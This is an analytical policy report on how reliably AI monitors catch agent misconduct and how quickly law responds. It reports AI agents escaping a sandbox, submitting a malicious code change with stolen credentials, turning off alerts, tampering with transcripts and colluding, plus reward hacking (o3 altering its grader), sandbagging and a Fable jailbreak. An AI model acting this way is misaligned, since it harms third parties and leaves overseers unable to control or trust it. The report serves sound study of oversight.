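### Fewer decisions for people

A company with thousands of agents cannot have people check every action. Even when one person supervises one agent, checking every action seems to offer little protection if that person has to answer a stream of uninformative requests. If a law only required human approval of each action, people would mostly approve actions without meaningful review.

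People can still review a small number of actions that would do serious harm and can wait. Anthropic says its auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Reviewers need to stay in practice because the cases that reach them will be harder than the ones the software handles.

They can also set limits before the agent starts, such as which files it may read and how much money it may move. In their survey, Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant agents more autonomy. More than half of the answers were requests for agents with clear bounds, visible actions or a way to undo those actions.

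## Can AI monitors be relied on?

If people review only a few serious cases, software has to find those cases first. Companies increasingly leave this to AI monitors, models that check other AI systems. Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags.

### METR's AI analysts

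The investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended heavily on AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days inside OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (word fragments). Even a transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, or 100 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. One person would need about 70 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

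The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Sol agents, often directing nested groups of other Sol agents, searched the transcripts and the message board and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. OpenAI gave the investigators free credits and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They used about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, examining one transcript from each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million, so routine monitoring has to be much shallower.

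The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A scan for one kind of misconduct missed several cases. The investigators took some time to notice some of these errors and expect that others remain.

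Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

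Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on Sol, and nearly all the others used an internal research model. The investigators saw no specific lie but were not confident they would have recognised one.

Their findings are easier to trust where they had another way to check them. To find out whether OpenAI had given them the relevant transcripts, they tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. A reader has more reason to trust that figure than an AI analyst's account of what an agent intended.

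They believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But that researcher would have needed 70 years, and they say the investigation would have been infeasible in the available time without AI.

### A test on labelled transcripts

Nobody knows everything the agents did in July, so we cannot calculate Sol's recall from the investigation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used transcripts that people had already checked. METR had collected these transcripts of AI agents working on its test tasks, and in 2025 it had human reviewers label some of them for misconduct. Hall and Thompson gave the transcripts to five models and compared the models' verdicts with the reviewers' labels. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano came from METR's original test, and the newer models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

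The test covered two kinds of misconduct:

- Reward hacking: an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task properly.
- Sandbagging: an agent hides what it can do, for example to avoid a penalty for having a dangerous skill.

At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging.

Some of the cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 altered the program that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and its chain of thought described the change. All five models detected this. Detection would be harder if an agent did not write down its plan.

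The sandbagging result is harder to interpret because researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to do badly and then removing the instruction from its reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different clues. The human labels also limit the test, since a monitor's score doesn't drop when it misses misconduct that the human reviewers missed too.

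Hall and Thompson wanted to test two more Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to classify the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have solved this, but Hall and Thompson kept as close as possible to METR's wording to make the results comparable. A company that switches its monitor to a newer model should check for such refusals, because a monitor cannot flag a transcript it refuses to classify.

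The reliability of AI monitors seems to depend heavily on how well the misconduct is hidden. In a study by Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that were openly committing sabotage and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The test covered only five models, so tossing a coin for each would get them all right one time in 32.

The results were worse in Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, which tested whether auditors could find sabotage in the code of nine AI research projects. Neither frontier models nor people with AI help could do so reliably. Sabotage can look like an ordinary mistake, so an auditor has to understand what the experiment should have done. A company cannot assume that a monitor with 80 per cent recall for sandbagging would do equally well on sabotage.

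### One real alarm in 626

Even a false-positive rate of 5 per cent produces many false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company has one million transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor performs as well as the best monitors did on sandbagging.

- Real alarms: 100 × 0.80 = 80. The monitor misses the other 20 harmful transcripts.
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995.
- All alarms: 80 + 49,995 = 50,075, so about one alarm in 626 is real.

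One employee spending five minutes on each alarm would need two years to check them all, and would see hundreds of false alarms for each real one. That kind of work makes reviewers stop paying attention.

The company would do much better with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| | 5 per cent false positives | 0.1 per cent false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 49,995 | about 1,000 |
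| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 626 | 1 in 13.5 |
| Time to check them all | about 4,170 hours | 90 hours |

The second column is optimistic because it assumes that recall stays at 80 per cent. A company can usually reduce false alarms by making the monitor flag only the clearest cases, but it then misses more of the harmful transcripts. Hall and Thompson found the same trade-off, since trying to catch every real problem produced more false alarms. If recall fell to 50 per cent, about one alarm in 21 would be real, and the monitor would miss 50 harmful transcripts instead of 20.

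False-positive rates far below 5 per cent are possible in practice. The automated check on Anthropic's internal agents blocked about 1 action in 47,000 in August. Even if every block was a mistake, the false-positive rate was only about 0.002 per cent. However, this figure doesn't measure the check's recall, and a check that blocks very little may also let a lot of harm through.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the misconduct is. If 10,000 of the million transcripts were harmful, the monitor with 5 per cent false positives would raise 8,000 real alarms and 49,500 false ones, so about one in seven would be real. A monitor that looks useful in a test where misconduct is common can therefore overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms in ordinary use, where misconduct is rarer.

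### Counting misconduct without catching every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where somebody has to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. A company can correct a count for the monitor's errors if it knows how often they occur:

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here p is the true share of harmful transcripts, q is the share the monitor flags, f is its false-positive rate, and r is its recall. If a monitor with the same 5 per cent false-positive rate and 80 per cent recall flags 6,500 of 100,000 transcripts, the true share is (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

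About 2,000 transcripts are therefore harmful. The monitor has flagged 1,600 of them, missed 400 and raised 4,900 false alarms, but the company still doesn't know which of the flagged transcripts are harmful, or which of the unflagged ones are. The estimate may be enough to decide whether a new model behaves worse than the last one, but it does not help a customer whose records were leaked in one of the 400 missed cases.

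The correction becomes unreliable when misconduct is very rare. With 100 harmful transcripts in a million, the monitor should flag 5.0075 per cent of the million, barely more than its false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If the false-positive rate were actually 5.1 per cent, the formula would give an estimate of about 1,400 harmful transcripts instead of 100. Monitors are therefore better for measuring common problems, such as cheating on tests, than for estimating the risk of a rare disaster.

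The answer also depends on what the monitor counts. A classifier in METR's investigation found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent. A company can't tell whether its agents are getting worse unless it keeps the definition constant.

Monitoring also has to account for changes in what the agents do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that changes in users, tasks and settings make it hard to compare models, and that people may have to watch a model for a long time to see a rare failure. OpenAI therefore also has auditor agents try to provoke misconduct by altering a model's tasks and surroundings. This can reveal rare failures sooner, but it does not show how often they would happen in ordinary work.

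### Shared blind spots

A second monitor helps only if it catches what the first one missed. If each monitor catches 80 per cent of harmful transcripts and their errors are unrelated, the first misses 20 out of 100 and the second catches 16 of those, leaving four undetected. If the second monitor misses the same transcripts as the first, all 20 go undetected.

Models from the same family are especially likely to share blind spots because their developer trains them on similar data and rewards similar behaviour. If training leads an agent to treat a harmful shortcut as normal, a monitor from the same family may do the same.

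The second Sol analyst's verdict on the malicious code change may be an example. According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. The analyst treated the other agents' approval as a reason to worry less. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to work together in some situations, which could explain both the agents' participation and the analyst's response to their approval. But the investigators relied on Sol for their analysis, so nobody knows whether another company's model would have judged the code change more harshly.

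AI companies often use their own models as monitors. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) describes a monitor for OpenAI's coding agents that the company built with its own GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor agents on its infrastructure and to help assess newly trained models. One practical reason is that a developer using its own model does not have to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. Hall and Thompson have started to study whether a model judges others from the same company too kindly, but they leave the question open.

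A monitor from another company would probably help, but its errors would not be completely independent, because AI companies use similar methods and train their models on much of the same public text. A second check that works in a different way may be better. For instance, a network log records that an agent contacted an outside server even if the agent's written reasoning sounds innocent. However, the log does not show whether the agent had a good reason to make the connection.

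### Separating the monitor from what it monitors

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that a company cannot govern its own AI, however good its monitors are. Some activities, such as driving, work no matter who does them, so a car that drives itself still gets its passengers home. But a football team that referees its own match is not refereeing, because a referee's authority has to come from outside the teams. Sawaf thinks oversight is like refereeing because it means judging another party.

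Sawaf accepts that serious oversight of an AI system needs deep access, but rejects the claim, often made by AI companies, that only insiders can have it. Bank supervisors and financial auditors can examine an organisation from the inside without belonging to it. Sawaf proposes a separate layer that connects to the AI system while it runs and assesses its behaviour. Outside authorities could see that behaviour and inspect the layer's decisions.

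This argument is stronger for decisions than for detection. If a monitor spots a data leak, the detection is equally valid no matter who owns the monitor. But someone then has to decide whether to stop the agent, and a company that profits from the agent has a reason to let it continue. After the 27 June alert, that decision was entirely up to OpenAI's own staff.

Sawaf also sets a very demanding standard. An arrangement passes only if it can handle every kind of threat, from a chatbot's bad advice to an AI system that acts against human interests. An outside monitor that missed a fifth of the harmful cases would fail this test as well, so the test is little help in choosing between imperfect arrangements.

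Independent investigators and independent monitoring models address different problems. METR's investigators were independent of OpenAI, which protected them from pressure to reach a convenient conclusion, but they used OpenAI's model to study OpenAI's agents and so were still exposed to that model's blind spots. A company could instead use a competitor's model as a monitor while its own managers decide what to do about the alarms. That would reduce the shared blind spots but would not remove the conflict of interest.

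Agents also must not be able to change the monitor. In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had interfered with its monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that more capable models are harder to supervise.

OpenAI was still investigating whether its models generally tend to avoid monitoring, and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. California's lawsuit against the company cites disclosures on both subjects, the Associated Press reports. But an agent with permission to change the monitoring software can do this kind of damage through a simple misunderstanding, without wanting to escape supervision. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor and its alerts on systems that the agents have no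 permission to change, even if it runs both the agents and those systems.

The finding about more capable models rests on indirect evidence. OpenAI measured how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Both abilities can grow as developers improve their models, and both could make the chain of thought less useful to a monitor. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. Still, a company should not assume that a monitor will have the same recall on next year's agents as it does on this year's.

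Training can make the problem worse. If developers penalise a model for admitting in its chain of thought that it is cheating, the model may keep cheating but stop admitting it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, according to Wijk and colleagues. This limits how the company can use its monitors' findings, because the most obvious response to an alarm is to train the model not to trigger it again.

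An outside monitor has drawbacks of its own. It needs access to confidential transcripts, which creates another place they could be stolen from. OpenAI limited how many raw passages of the agents' reasoning METR could publish, even in an investigation it had welcomed. If a developer could choose and pay its outside monitor, the monitor would depend on its client much as a private auditor does.

### Tired and absent reviewers

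Even if most of these criticisms are right, defenders of AI monitors can argue that the person who would otherwise do the checking is rarely an attentive expert. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the people did. Redwood Research found that neither AI monitors nor people with AI help reliably detected the sabotage.

Sometimes no reviewer is in place. OpenAI admits that it was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the company intends) in the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began. When it later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors switched on, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

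The replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked in July. OpenAI ran it itself, has published no independent check, and had already studied the attack when it expanded its monitoring. A case from September is better evidence because it happened during live training. When a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This one success does not show how many other incidents the monitors missed.

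Defenders also argue that a company can combine several imperfect checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a system with four automated layers:

1. Activation probes, which are small and cheap classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can read the agent's whole history.
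4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

This is a practical way to reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a second check examines the 50,075 alarms from the earlier example, catches 90 per cent of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, it passes on 72 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones, so one in 36 is real. A third check, equally accurate and independent, would leave about 65 real alarms and 125 false ones, so roughly one in three would be real. A person could check those 190 alarms in two days.

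But each layer also misses some of the harmful cases. The first monitor caught 80 of the 100, and only 65 reached a person. The later checks cannot recover the 20 that the first one missed, because they only receive what it passes on.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI partly deals with this by making the probes very sensitive and sending a random 5 per cent of unflagged activity to the AI reviewer. In the example, that sample would include on average one of the 20 missed transcripts, so it would mainly help the company estimate how much the probes miss. For its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding agents, OpenAI skips the probes and sends all activity straight to the AI reviewer.

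Layers of protection work better when each can stop the harm by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this approach as defence in depth, which combines training the model to behave well with sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Suppose a sandbox fails to stop one escape attempt in ten, and a monitor misses one escape in five. If the failures are unrelated, one attempt in 50 gets past both.

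The Hugging Face incident shows how easily such failures can coincide. The sandbox failed during an evaluation for which OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards and was not running its misalignment monitors. A company that multiplies the failure rates of its layers will therefore underestimate the risk unless it also checks whether one decision, such as exempting an evaluation from the usual safeguards, could remove several layers at once.

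The comparison with tired reviewers also assumes that the company would give its agents the same freedom without a monitor. If it lets the agents see customer records only because it has a monitor, the risk may increase even if the monitor catches 80 per cent of the leaks.

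## How quickly law has acted on AI

OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors in the evaluations where the Hugging Face attack began. A law could have required this monitoring, but only if it had been in force by July 2026. The time governments take to act on AI varies widely. The EU took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, while an order from the US Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models taken offline the same day.

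### The AI Act's timetable

The table counts the months from the European Commission's proposal to each main stage of the Act.

| Date | Stage | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models start to apply | 51 |
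| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 87 |

Measurements of the lawmaking gap usually end when a law enters into force. This makes the EU look faster than it was, because hardly any of the AI Act's duties applied when it entered into force in August 2024. A bank that uses AI to assess loans will have had more than six and a half years' notice by the time the high-risk duties apply to it.

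Some of the delay in passing the EU's AI Act was useful. The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on such models. If they had passed the proposal unchanged within a year, the law would not have covered the models behind today's agents.

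The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The technical standards that companies were meant to follow ran late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, which lawmakers agreed to before the first deadline. The EU took more than three years to write the rules but less than nine months to delay them, so it can amend the Act fairly quickly, at least when the change relaxes a duty.

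By December 2026, the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for only four months. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to expect a finished case. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would end in a fine in August 2028.

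### What a 39-month delay could mean

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology changes in the meantime. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ months per doubling)

For the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, METR's older and newer doubling times give very different results:

- Doubling every seven months: 2^(39 ÷ 7) ≈ 47.5-fold growth.
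- Doubling every four months: 2^(39 ÷ 4) ≈ 860-fold growth.

The two numbers show how much the result depends on which trend is used, since the same delay looks 18 times worse with the faster one. They don't record what happened between 2021 and 2024. They also measure the length of tasks that models can complete rather than the harm models can do.

Faster lawmaking would help a good deal but would not remove the problem. If the EU had taken half as long, the growth would have been about 7-fold on the slower trend and 29-fold on the faster one. To keep growth to one doubling, lawmakers would have to finish within four to seven months, which few parliaments could do with a law of this size.

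As AI develops, a numerical threshold can become outdated sooner than a rule that forbids specific conduct. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The drafters expected that figure to become outdated, so they let the European Commission change it without new legislation.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

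Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against that use, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5.21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the national security concern. The company believed the reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government had heard of the jailbreak from Amazon.

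The order used export-control law, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The law was a poor fit because the order applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including American companies that had built Fable into their software.

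On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that when it gave other models the same work, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. If that is right, the government took a model offline for something people could already do with its competitors. But Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and outsiders can't check it against the letter, which contained no specifics.

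### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. He did not need a new AI law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out two claims:

- Unfair competition: California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
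- Public nuisance: this covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state says the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

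The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also says OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Bonta also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, would together pay $400,000. The total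 could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, but the ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press quotes him as saying the company has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with its models' behaviour since the attack. He listed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

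No court has ruled on any of this, and a ruling may be years away. In 2000, Santa Clara County in California sued makers of lead paint. The case came to center on a claim of public nuisance, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. The case is extreme, but it shows why the date a state files a lawsuit is a poor guide to when a company will have to do anything.

### What governments give up for speed

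The Commerce Department and Bonta could act quickly because they used powers that lawmakers had granted long before for other purposes, so nobody had to negotiate or pass a new law. But a law written for exports or nuisances does not specify what an AI developer must do to comply.

In June, this left Anthropic uncertain. It complied but objected that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier models, because no company can make its safeguards fully resistant to jailbreaks. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default".

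Executive action can also be slow. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the ones it considered onerous. The Justice Department set up a task force within weeks to challenge such laws, but Commerce's list was stalled well after its deadline, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Reviewing the laws of 50 states takes longer than stopping one company's product, which officials can do in an afternoon.

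A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. President Biden's main executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

A court's reasoning is public and both sides can appeal, but a lawsuit responds to something that has already happened, and the judgment binds only the parties. Google or Meta could learn from a ruling against OpenAI what a court considers careless, but they would have to wait for the ruling, and they might learn little from a settlement.

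A statute can bind every developer before any harm occurs, and a later government needs a majority to repeal it. Lawmakers can still give up some of that durability, as the EU did when it postponed the high-risk duties. In June 2026, the US representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Both those duties and the draft's freeze on state laws about how developers build AI would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

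### Whether developers changed what they did

The export controls have the best-documented effect. Anthropic has confirmed that it switched off two models because the government ordered it to. While the order was in force, the company worked with the government to train a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

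Anthropic made promises too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list includes giving officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The company says some of this work began before the order, which would mean the order did not prompt all of it.

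It is harder to say whether any of this made people safer. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, blocking one technique in Fable prevented very little harm. Early government access could help more, because officials might find a serious problem before a model's release rather than three days after.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after discussions with the government. OpenAI was responding to a request, not a legal order. Anthropic's experience may have made OpenAI more willing to agree, but there is no direct evidence of this.

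The California lawsuit has had no comparable effect so far. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July, but it announced much of this in August, and the Los Angeles Times describes those changes as a response to the attack. Bonta did not subpoena the company until September, according to that newspaper, or October, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI may have expected legal trouble as early as July, as any company would after breaking into another's servers, but outsiders cannot tell whether it acted for that reason, out of embarrassment or out of real concern for safety. Nor can they tell what motivated the voluntary pauses of the summer.

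Bonta's investigation has produced information, however. His complaint made public the figure of more than 80 incidents. His office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions, but a lawsuit gives the office stronger means of getting answers.

The AI Act's influence has been less direct. In the summer of 2025, before its duties on general-purpose models applied, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that the Commission had arranged to help developers comply. Meta refused. Signing commits a developer to a written framework for managing severe risks, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published such frameworks before the code existed. The code therefore did not cause them to write the originals, though it may have made the frameworks harder to drop.

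### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

It will not have the numbers to legislate alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate.

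| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster (a delaying tactic) in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

The override figures assume that every member votes. It seems possible to find four Republican senators for an AI safety bill, since several such bills already have Republican sponsors, but it is much harder to find 11 who would defy their own president.

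On 20 November, Trump said he would veto the bills that Democrats sent him and could keep doing so for the rest of his term (Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him* (2026)). He did not mention AI. He also said that the veto might bring Democrats to compromise, and that he was open to a deal on healthcare. In September, he had already dismissed calls for AI guardrails and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)).

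Some Democrats and their allies think Trump can be persuaded. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, says of him that "he changes his mind every day" (McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). That is a reason not to treat a veto as certain, though Trump could also be persuaded and then reverse himself.

Bills with support from both parties have the best chance. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes two of them:

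- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to suspend them or shut them down. If a system were causing harm, the Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence would have authority to step in.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, monitoring them in real time, and revoking their access.

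The kill-switch requirement would have changed little on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could already stop the run but chose not to. The officials' power to intervene might have mattered more, but only if someone had told them about the agents. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks Congress should focus on mandatory monitoring instead, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to what he wants, and to the machine-speed designs that register agents and cancel their credentials. However, NIST's standards are usually voluntary unless another law or a contract makes them binding.

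Support from both parties has not been enough so far. In September, the Senate, then under Republican control, blocked Republican senator John Kennedy's bill to require an emergency shutdown mechanism. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Obernolte. Lau and colleagues relay a report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and without him the bill would lose its Republican co-author.

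National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* suggests that Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the yearly defence budget. The president could still veto the bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days, the only time it overrode a veto in his first term.

Congress can take some actions without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena documents. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Congress can also refuse to fund the administration's AI programmes. It can decline to override state laws as well. Leading House Democrats have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A company can ignore that request more easily than a subpoena, and neither lets Congress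 stop a model.

States will probably act sooner. Lau and colleagues count six more states where Democrats now control both the governorship and the legislature, and five where they won the attorney general's office from Republicans, including Texas and Ohio. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot did to users. A new attorney general could bring a case like Bonta's under existing state law, without waiting for Congress or the president.

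## What automated trading and missile defence show

Laws written for AI are too new to show whether a legal duty to install fast controls works, but finance has a longer record. American regulators have required automatic controls on brokers' trading software since 2011, and US exchanges have had rules for halting the whole stock market since 1988. Armies have long used air-defence systems that identify targets for crews who have very little time to decide. Both fields have had serious failures, which official investigators described in detail.

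### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell a very large number of E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each minute, the program sold an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next.

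High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales and then began to sell too. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though real demand had not increased.

At 28 seconds past 2.45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, prices stabilised and the market began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund manager's program was still selling at 2.51 pm, when the market was rising. Slides that the SEC (2010) and the futures regulator presented that month also show the rebound starting at the pause.

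CME Group (2010) says the pause brought buyers back by letting traders enter, change and cancel orders. Few people can read a collapsing market and place an order in five seconds, so the pause probably worked mainly by giving other firms' software time to respond. It interrupted a feedback loop between programs without any human review. CME has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but a committee advising the regulators also thought it had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that five seconds could be too short after a big news event.

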